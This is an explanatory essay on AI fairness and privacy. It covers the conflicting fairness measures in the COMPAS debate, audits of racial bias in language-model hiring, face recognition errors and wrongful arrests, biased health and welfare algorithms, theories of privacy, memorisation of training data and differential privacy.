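ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants because, among defendants who didn't reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Northpointe replied that a flag meant roughly the same thing for both groups, since about six in ten flagged defendants of either race reoffended.

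ProPublica and Northpointe measured different things. ProPublica measured how likely the system is to flag a defendant who won't commit another crime, which is what such a defendant would want to know. Northpointe measured how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend, which is what a judge needs to know when looking at a flag.

Some critics said that ProPublica should have counted only higher scores as flags, but Chouldechova found a substantial gap in error rates at a higher cut-off too. Differences in criminal history didn't entirely explain the gap either. Among people who didn't reoffend, black defendants' odds of being flagged were 2.6 times those of white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.72.

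*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had made a substantial mistake in building its dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changes the false positive rate, the false negative rate or overall accuracy, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it lowers the precision, meaning that a smaller share of flagged people reoffended than ProPublica reported.

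### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova showed that the two sides' standards usually can't both be met. In the proof, p is the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), PPV is precision, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate, all written as fractions.

The system correctly flags a fraction 1 − FNR of the people who reoffend, so correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. With a precision of 70%, for instance, there are three wrong flags for every seven correct ones. Multiplying these gives the share of the group that the system wrongly flags. To get the false positive rate, divide by the share who don't reoffend, which is 1 − p:

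FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two parts of the formula are the same for both groups. Their false positive rates can then be equal only if their base rates are also equal, unless the system makes no wrong flags or catches nobody.

Suppose a system has 70% precision and a 30% false negative rate in both of these groups:

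| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 30% | 90/700 = about 13% |

A person in Group A who won't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as someone in Group B who won't, even though the system is equally precise and misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups. If the developer raised Group B's false positive rate to 30% while still catching 210 reoffenders, precision in that group would fall to 50%. A flag would then indicate a different chance of reoffending in each group, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the two groups differently.

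Under one such compromise, COMPAS would have the same precision for both groups, and its false positive rate for black defendants would fall to the rate for white defendants. Chouldechova calculated that the system would then have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders instead of 28%.

The formula also shows that different base rates account for most of the COMPAS gap in false positive rates. If we keep either group's precision and false negative rate but give it the other group's base rate, its false positive rate moves by 15 to 17 percentage points, out of an actual gap of 21. But those base rates come from arrests, and if police were more likely to catch black offenders than white ones, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing.

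*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for probability scores, without needing a cut-off. It considered three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that in each group about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who don't reoffend.

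They showed that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Nearly meeting them requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result holds for any method of scoring, so replacing the software with a panel of judges wouldn't avoid the conflict.

### Why "remove bias" is an incomplete instruction

A law that required developers to remove bias from a reoffending score wouldn't specify which measure to equalise. The best choice depends partly on what happens to people who are flagged. Suppose a judge adds a year to the sentence of every defendant whom COMPAS flags. Among people who wouldn't have reoffended, black defendants would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants, because the false positive rates differ by 21 points. If a flag instead gave someone a place in a drug treatment programme,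 the reoffenders whom COMPAS failed to flag would have the most reason to complain, and it missed a larger share of white reoffenders than of black ones.

Legislators could also require the system to flag the same share of each group. Chouldechova thinks this standard suits hiring or university admissions, but is hard to justify for predicting reoffending. In the example above, the system flags 50% of Group A and 30% of Group B. To equalise those shares, the developer would have to stop flagging some of the riskier people in A or start flagging some of the safer people in B.

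The law may also restrict how developers can equalize error rates. Chouldechova suggests that equal error rates may sometimes be the best aim, and that developers could achieve them by using a different cut-off for each group. But a cut-off that depends on race is unequal treatment, and in the United States it would invite a claim of disparate treatment. If a legislature required equal error rates and also banned race-based cut-offs, developers might have little choice but to make the predictions worse.

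Ignoring a protected attribute can cause unfairness too. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so the label exaggerated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

These results are sometimes taken to mean that complaints about bias are hopeless, since any system will fail some test. That goes too far, because some disparities are unfair on every measure. Suppose 30% of people reoffend in both of two groups:

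| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 70% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 13% | 21% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 50% |

The system is worse for Group D in every row, and the base rates are equal, so no theorem makes this gap unavoidable. If the gap exists because the developer had too few records from Group D, collecting more could help that group without making the system worse for Group C.

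The conflict also shrinks as base rates converge or predictions improve. If 50% of one group and 48% of another reoffend, the system with 70% precision and 30% false negatives has false positive rates of 30% and 28%, a gap few people would worry about. With the original base rates of 50% and 30%, raising precision to 90% and cutting false negatives to 10% would reduce the false positive rates to 10% and 4%. Nobody may ever predict crime that well, but a company could plausibly reach that level on easier tasks.

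Unequal treatment is easier to identify than any of these error rates. If a lender's model approves an application and then rejects the same application under a different name, the lender can't attribute the difference to base rates, because the financial details are the same.

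## Evidence that AI systems discriminate, and how they compare with people

Economists were testing for discrimination by varying the names on job applications, a method called a correspondence study, long before anyone used a language model to read applications. In 2001 and 2002, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés, randomly giving each a name common among either white or black Americans. Résumés with white names got callbacks 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for those with black names.

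In 2017 Lincoln Quillian and colleagues combined 28 American field experiments and found that white applicants had received 36% more callbacks than black applicants since 1989, with no sign that the gap was shrinking. In a 2022 paper, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported sending about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US employers. A black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25%. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. A slightly biased AI screener could therefore reduce discrimination at some companies and increase it at others.

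### Language models reading résumés

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran a similar test on 14 language models. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates came in 24,024 pairs, and the two in each pair were identical except for their names.

| Who decided | Lead of white names over black names, in percentage points |
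|---|---|
| Employers in Boston and Chicago, 2001–02 | 3.2 |
| 108 large US employers, 2019–21 | 2.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.1 (no reliable gap) |

Every model from 2024 or later either favoured black names or showed no reliable gap. Most also favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-3.5 was about as biased as human employers when compared with the 2.1 points that Kline's team reported as its main result. Gao and colleagues say it was more biased than employers, but they use an adjusted figure of 1.6 points for the employers.

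The researchers suggest that developers' later training first pushed models past neutrality and then back towards it. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and couldn't inspect how any of the models were trained. A white man whom a model rejects because of his name also has grounds for complaint, both morally and under American employment law.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less evidence of discrimination. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five current models and planned 36 comparisons between groups. A few of 36 comparisons will look significant by luck, and after they corrected for this, no significant differences remained. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, with a racial gap of 0.2 percentage points.

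To check that their method could detect bias, they planted artificial disparities in some rankings. The method reliably detected large disparities, but not ones as small as those researchers are debating. Given their results, a large bias from names is unlikely in these models under these prompts, but the method could have missed a small one.

When Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models four identical applications under names of different races, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked what the task was for, the models identified it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties don't prove a hidden preference. The researchers got more informative rankings by mixing stronger and weaker applicants. In those rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any difference in race or sex,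 and possibly more.

### Why audits disagree

Other audits have found bias against minorities. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews several, including one in which black women got the least favourable advice across 42 prompt templates and another in which models' hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, though not consistently across prompts. Audits disagree partly because they test different types of model. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that match résumés to job descriptions, as a search engine would, and found that they favoured white names in 85% of tests. These models don't hold conversations, so they may not have had the work that developers do to make chatbots polite and fair.

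Bias can also depend on the prompt. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks reported in 2025 that models that had looked fair in simple tests became biased when the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the best candidates. The gaps in interview rates reached 12% and favoured black and female applicants.

The same bias can have a proportionally larger effect when an employer is more selective. Suppose a name shifts a candidate's score by a twentieth of a standard deviation, a very small amount, and that scores follow a bell curve. If an employer interviews 56% of applicants, the shift changes a candidate's chance of an interview by about two percentage points, or 3.5% of their original chance. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the change is half a point, but that is 10% of their original chance. An audit with a high pass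 rate can therefore understate the relative effect of a bias at a company that rejects almost everyone.

Bias can also go unnoticed when a recruiter asks a model only to summarise résumés. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) generated nearly a million such summaries from 1,073 invented résumés and traced the bias mainly to how favourably the model described the candidate. An audit of the model's yes-or-no decisions would miss this, because the recruiter makes the decision after reading the summary.

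A name is only one clue to a person's background. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models the same content in standard American English and in African American English. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, although they described black people favourably when asked about them directly. Those models are now old, but an employer still can't assume that a model unaffected by names is also unaffected by dialect, a women's college or a gap in employment.

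### AI interviewers in real hiring

Field experiments can give some evidence of who would be good at the job, which name-swap tests don't. In one that Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported in 2025, a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group. Applicants interviewed by the AI got 12% more job offers, and more of them were still employed after a month. They were also about half as likely to report sex discrimination.

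That last result is encouraging, but it measures only what applicants noticed. A woman would usually notice an interviewer asking whether she plans to have children, but she can't tell whether someone marked her answers down. The experiment tested AI as an interviewer, so it provides little evidence about AI that chooses whom to hire.

In a 2025 experiment, Ada Aka and colleagues compared two ways of screening about 37,000 applicants for junior software jobs. Some went through ordinary résumé screening, and others did an AI-led video interview first. Later interviewers, who didn't know which route a candidate had taken, passed 53% of those from the AI route and 29% of those from résumé screening. The AI route also tended to select younger people with less experience. That may be reasonable for a junior job, but patterns like this lead to age discrimination lawsuits.

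### Mobley v. Workday

The most important of these lawsuits began in February 2023. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software handles job applications for employers, and was rejected every time. Some of the rejections allegedly came within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*.

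Workday wasn't going to employ Mobley, so his lawyers argue that it acted as the employers' agent, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. In July 2024 the court let the case proceed. The judge rejected claims that Workday meant to discriminate, leaving those of disparate impact. In June 2026 she let claims under California law go forward because Workday has its headquarters there, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports.

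On May 16, 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join as a group. The legal standard at this first step is low, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that employers typically try to get the decision reversed once both sides have exchanged evidence. More than 15,000 people joined. On September 14, 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability.

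Workday opposed both groups on November 10, in filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000, that each employer chooses and configures those features, and that the employers' own staff decide whom to reject. It also says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data didn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation. The judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has ruled on whether the software discriminates.

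One of Workday's arguments is weaker than it looks. Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. But people join a lawsuit like this because employers turned them down, so their outcomes would look alike whatever the software did. A useful comparison would use the success rates of all applicants at both kinds of employer.

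Mobley's own record proves little either. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made over 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, about one in 2,700 people who each sent 100 applications would get no offers. Among a million such people, that would be hundreds.

### One system, many employers

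Mobley's complaint raises a problem that a test of one employer can't detect. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all ten will reject only about 6 qualified people in a million. If they all use the same system with the same settings, all ten will reject 300,000 in a million. The total number of wrong rejections is the same in both cases, but in the second they all fall on the same people.

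The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that this concentration is wrong in itself, even if the people excluded don't belong to any protected group. An employer with a silly rule, such as rejecting everyone who uses a certain font, does limited damage if other employers have different rules. If every employer adopts the same rule, some people can't get work at all.

Experiments support part of this. In 2023 Connor Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text, and found that every company's product failed on the same inputs more often than would be expected if their errors were unrelated. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 language models. On one benchmark, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes,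 even when different companies had built them. Using systems from different companies may therefore protect applicants less than one would hope.

However, human employers' mistakes are also correlated. A black applicant in Kline's experiment faced the same prejudice at one company after another, even without shared software. Workday's customers also configure their own tools, so the same system may produce different results for different employers. And a shared fault is easier to correct, since the developer can change one product instead of retraining thousands of recruiters. We still lack evidence from real people, which would require following the same applicants across many employers that use the same tool. The data in the Workday case might eventually allow that.

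### Face recognition

Much of the public debate about biased AI started with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The study tested how accurately products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii labelled faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. None of the products mislabelled more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst mislabelled 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini repeated the test with Deborah Raji later that year, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%.

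*Gender Shades* tested how accurately software guesses someone's sex from a photograph. People often cite it as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task: deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, tested face recognition in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), running 189 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

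The rate at which algorithms wrongly matched two different people often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality photographs, the rate was highest for people from West and East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests the training data mattered. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap between groups in false matches.

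Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes current demographic differences in NIST's top-ranked face recognition algorithms as very low. Many other algorithms still have a large relative gap, although Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that the absolute gap is often under one percentage point.

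Whether that is reassuring depends on the use. An algorithm might wrongly match one pair in a million for one group and one in 10,000 for another. Both rates are fine for unlocking a phone. But if police compared a photograph with 19 million others, they would produce 19 false matches for the first group and 1,900 for the second.

Older software is also still in use. In a 2025 test sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, some systems relying on older, openly available methods found a face in the image for 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but about 76% of darker-skinned people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026).

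British police search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs by face around 25,000 times a month. A government laboratory tested the algorithm they use, and The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) reports that at a lower setting it produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), officers must check every result by eye and look for other evidence. The government has bought a replacement algorithm, and a companion *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office says that it has settings with no significant variation between groups.

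In the United States, some police officers have skipped those checks. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, list 14 people whom police wrongly arrested after a false match, most of them black. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents several of the 14. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Police in New York arrested Trevis Williams although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

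Police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a bad cheque in 2024. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge refused to dismiss his lawsuit. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

Biased algorithms may explain part of the racial pattern in these arrests, but nobody has shown how much. Grother and colleagues point out that investigators often set a system to return a fixed number of candidates, say 50, however poor the matches. The list then always includes innocent people, and whether one of them is arrested depends on what the officer does next. In at least seven of the cases, police put the match in a photo line-up and a witness picked that person, which is unsurprising because the software had chosen them for looking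 like the culprit.

The known cases are also a minimum, because some police never disclose that they used the technology. There is no good comparison with police work done without it, but the older method of relying on eyewitnesses was also unsafe. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about two-thirds of the American convictions that DNA evidence has overturned.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

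The best-documented case of an unfair label comes from American hospitals, which used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of the algorithm's scores for about 6,000 black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. It predicted cost about equally well for both races. But hospitals and insurers spent roughly $1,800 a year less on black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because black patients had worse access to care. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the algorithm had ranked patients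 by health, the black share of those who qualified would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer's team then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. This reduced the excess illness among black patients by 84%. Doctors could overrule the original scores, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. These figures are for one product several years ago. The mistake is still easy to make, because hospitals keep much tidier records of what they spent than of how ill people were.

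### Judges against an algorithm

When New York judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, they are legally supposed to consider only whether that person will return to court. In 2018, another team that included Jon Kleinberg, who helped prove that fairness measures conflict, asked whether an algorithm would have made better decisions. This is hard to answer because nobody knows whether jailed defendants would have returned to court if released.

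Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. The team used this to compare the algorithm with strict judges. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, because their behaviour after release was known. The algorithm then picked the riskiest of them to jail, until it had jailed as many as a strict judge would. On this basis, it could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without more failures to appear. It could have done so while reducing the share of black and Hispanic people in jail.

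This simulation is the strongest evidence here that software can be more accurate than people and produce less racial disparity, but it assumes that judges follow the algorithm. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened when Virginia's judges were given risk scores to use in sentencing. The judges often departed from the recommendations, for example to be lenient with young defendants, and the researchers found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

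### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands provides the clearest case of severe harm on a large scale. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* describes how the model learned from earlier claims and raised the risk scores of applicants who were not Dutch citizens. The officials who reviewed high-scoring claims got no explanation for the scores. The Dutch privacy regulator later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million for that and related practices.

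The model only decided whom to check. Officials and judges then read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Officials labelled many parents grossly negligent, which barred them from repaying in instalments. Officials themselves also searched for applicants by nationality, and in 2014 they stopped payments to about 300 families because they suspected the childminding agency those families used.

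A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed ministers, lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

The compensation figures don't separate families the model selected from those officials found in other ways. A model that ignored nationality would have spread the harm more evenly, but under the same law it could have ruined just as many people. If the tax authority had responded to a high score by asking for the missing receipt, a biased model would still have discriminated against foreign parents, but the harm would have been extra paperwork.

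### From unequal results to a guardrail

The health algorithm, the Dutch model and the face recognition tests establish that the harm occurs, which is the first of the five claims needed to justify a guardrail. The evidence that today's language models discriminate in hiring is much weaker, and it is uncertain which group any bias would favor.

The second claim, that AI adds to the harm, has patchy support. GPT-3.5 roughly matched human employers, and its successors treated black applicants better. The bail study suggests that careful use of an algorithm could reduce disparities. Most of the studies with the strongest evidence of harm lacked a comparison with what people would have done without the system.

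On the third claim, existing law provides remedies, but slowly. Kimberlee Williams was still seeking accountability five years after her arrest. Dutch law was part of the problem, so it wouldn't have helped if officials had followed it more faithfully.

There is less evidence on the last two claims, that a guardrail would work and that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. The corrected health algorithm shows that a technical fix can work when somebody finds the right fault. British policing provides an example of a drawback. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces complained when a more accurate setting on their database produced fewer potential suspects, and got the biased setting back. To judge whether the forces were right, someone would have to count how many of the lost leads pointed to the guilty person.

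## Privacy: how AI systems expose, infer and spread personal information

A face recognition search needs a database of faces. British police search custody photographs they took themselves. The American company Clearview AI built its database by copying billions of photographs from social media and other websites. Most of those photographs were online because the people in them, or their friends, had posted them, so whether Clearview invaded anyone's privacy depends on how privacy is defined.

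### Three accounts of privacy

The simplest account of privacy equates it with secrecy. On this view, people lose privacy only when others learn a fact they had kept hidden, so they can't lose it over something already public.

A second account treats privacy as control over personal information. In 1967 the American legal scholar Alan Westin defined it as people's claim to decide for themselves "when, how, and to what extent" others learn about them. Data protection law draws heavily on this idea, which is why it gives people rights to see, correct and delete their records.

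In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a third account, contextual integrity. She argued that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people shared it. Applying this means asking whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. For example, a doctor may discuss a patient's drinking with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

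Here is a hard case for all three. A woman posts on a public forum for runners. Over two months she mentions pulling out of a marathon, giving up coffee and feeling sick in the mornings. Her employer uses a language model to analyze its staff's public accounts. The model infers that she is pregnant, which she has told nobody, and she then misses a promotion.

If privacy means secrecy, it is unclear whether inferring a woman's pregnancy from her posts invades her privacy. Each post was public, so in one sense no secret was revealed. If the pregnancy itself was the secret, it was revealed, but then an observant friend who guessed it would also have invaded her privacy.

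The control account explains her complaint better, since she chose to publish the posts but not the conclusion drawn from them. But nobody can control what other people work out, and no consent form could list every possible deduction. European law nevertheless takes some account of such deductions. In 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice held that data can count as sensitive if someone could deduce a sensitive fact from it. In that case, a partner's name could reveal a person's sexual orientation.

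Nissenbaum's account explains this case best. Runners share details of their training with other runners. A forum member who guesses something about a runner's health from those details and tells no one doesn't break the norms of the forum or the workplace, but an employer that uses them to learn about someone's health breaks both.

The weakness of this account is that norms change. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) recalls that every home in American cities used to receive a book listing nearly everyone's address and phone number, which people now treat as intimate. Norms can also loosen, so a company that scrapes for long enough might make scraping normal. Nissenbaum replies by asking whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting. Secretly guessing who is pregnant fails that test because it doesn't help anyone run and makes employment less fair.

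None of the accounts fully covers wrong guesses. If the employer wrongly guessed that the woman was pregnant, it learned nothing true about her, but she still missed the promotion.

### Collection without consent

Developers gather training data with a crawler, a program that follows links and copies the pages it finds. They filter the copies and train a model on what remains. The pages include obituaries, complaints about landlords and posts that people wrote as teenagers, and the people concerned are usually not told. If one of them later gets a page taken down, the model doesn't change, because training has already adjusted its weights.

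Four Canadian regulators investigated how OpenAI collected training data for the early versions of ChatGPT. The data came from scraped pages, licensed datasets and users' conversations, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*. In May 2026 the regulators concluded that the company had broken federal and provincial privacy laws. Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws* reports their findings that OpenAI had collected too much personal information without valid consent, that ChatGPT had produced false statements about people, and that Canadians had trouble getting their data corrected or deleted.

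Clearview's software turns each scraped face in its database into a list of numbers. When a police officer uploads a photograph of a stranger, the software returns the closest matches, with links to the pages they came from. The photographs in the database were already public, but before Clearview, someone who had one couldn't easily find the name of the person in it.

Scraping personal data has led to at least one clear case of harm. In 2022, police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for six days over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited, after Louisiana investigators relied on a Clearview match. For most people whose text or photographs a company has scraped, the effect is much harder to identify. Including one forum post among trillions of words of training data probably doesn't affect its author unless a model reproduces it.

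### Memorisation

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in its training data. It improves mostly by learning general patterns, such as grammar, but it can also reduce its error by storing a passage that appears hundreds of times. The developer doesn't intend this, and can't easily see it because no single weight holds the text.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which people often confuse. A model has memorised a passage if it has stored it in its weights, and someone extracts the passage by getting the model to reproduce it. Researchers usually infer memorisation from extraction, so they need a match too long to be a coincidence. The usual minimum is 50 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or about 37 words.

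In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and checked 1,800 samples they suspected of containing memorised text. They found it in 604 of them. Outside news stories, 46 samples named individuals, and 32 had contact details, half of them for private people. Carlini's group later found that larger models memorise more, and that models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data.

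Production models, the ones companies sell to the public, have safeguards against this. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on copyrighted books in August and September 2025. In their most successful runs, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They didn't have to get around any safeguards with Gemini and Grok. However, they chose books they had reason to think models had memorized, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

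Some larger claims are less well supported. Another 2026 study reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper points out that it counted matches as short as five words and pooled model output about a hundred times the length of the book. With that much text, a model that had never seen the book would produce many of its ordinary phrases by chance. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were genuine.

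A bestseller is also a poor guide to how much personal data a model will reproduce, because it is copied and quoted all over the internet and a private person's phone number usually isn't. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether open models could complete email addresses and phone numbers from their training data, in 32 languages. Given the text just before each one, the largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers.

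Even those few successes were mostly guesses. The prompt often contained the person's name and employer, which are enough to guess an email address in the usual format. For many of the correct phone numbers, the prompt included a fax number that differed by a digit or two. When Luo and colleagues counted only the cases without such clues, the success rate fell almost to zero.

This is good news, but the models had at most 13 billion weights, far fewer than leading commercial models, and larger models memorise more. Developers also often fine-tune models on much more sensitive material than web pages. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that such models can reveal personal details from the documents used to fine-tune them, though the effect varied a lot between models. Fine-tuning a model on a hospital's patient letters is therefore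 more worrying than training one on a company website that lists someone's email address.

A chatbot can also look up and give out an address it never memorised. According to the OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025), an automated summary of news reports, xAI's Grok gave users the home addresses and phone numbers of people who weren't public figures, often without resistance. The privacy group EPIC thinks Grok got them from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records. When EPIC asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", all four at first refused. The test was easy because the question didn't name anyone.

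### Differential privacy

Developers can limit memorisation by training a model so that no single record has much effect on it. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes this exact. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one person's record is in only one of them. A randomised procedure M, such as a way of training a model, is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

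P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the chance of any result, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

An old survey technique uses randomness to protect people's privacy. A researcher asks whether you have ever taken illegal drugs, and you secretly toss a coin. If it lands heads, you answer truthfully. If it lands tails, you toss again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. People who have taken drugs will answer yes 75% of the time, and everyone else 25% of the time. The ratio between these is 3, so ε, the limit on privacy loss in differential privacy, is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. The researcher can still estimate how common drug use is, but a yes from you is only weak evidence that you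 have taken drugs.

Suppose δ is zero and a snoop thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that your record is in a model's training data. Studying the trained model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. If ε is 1, they rise to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. If ε is 8, they can rise to 2,981 to 99, or about 97%.

| ε | Highest suspicion after seeing the model, starting from 1% |
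|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 8 | 97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually fall well short of them. A model with an ε of 8 may leak nothing in practice, but its developer can't use the formula to show that.

To train a model with differential privacy, the developer caps how far each example can move the weights and adds random noise to every adjustment. The noise makes the model less accurate. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model with an ε of at most 2 (a lower ε means stronger privacy), and found no detectable memorisation in its tests. Google said the model was about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier.

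VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single stretch of training text rather than a person. If your address appears in four stretches, the limits multiply, so an ε of 2 becomes 8 and the ceiling rises from 6.9% to 97%. To protect a person across all their records, a developer has to know which records belong to whom, and web pages aren't sorted by person.

Differential privacy also doesn't protect the woman on the running forum. The model had learned the signs of pregnancy from other people's posts, so hers didn't need to be in its training data.

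### Inference and identification

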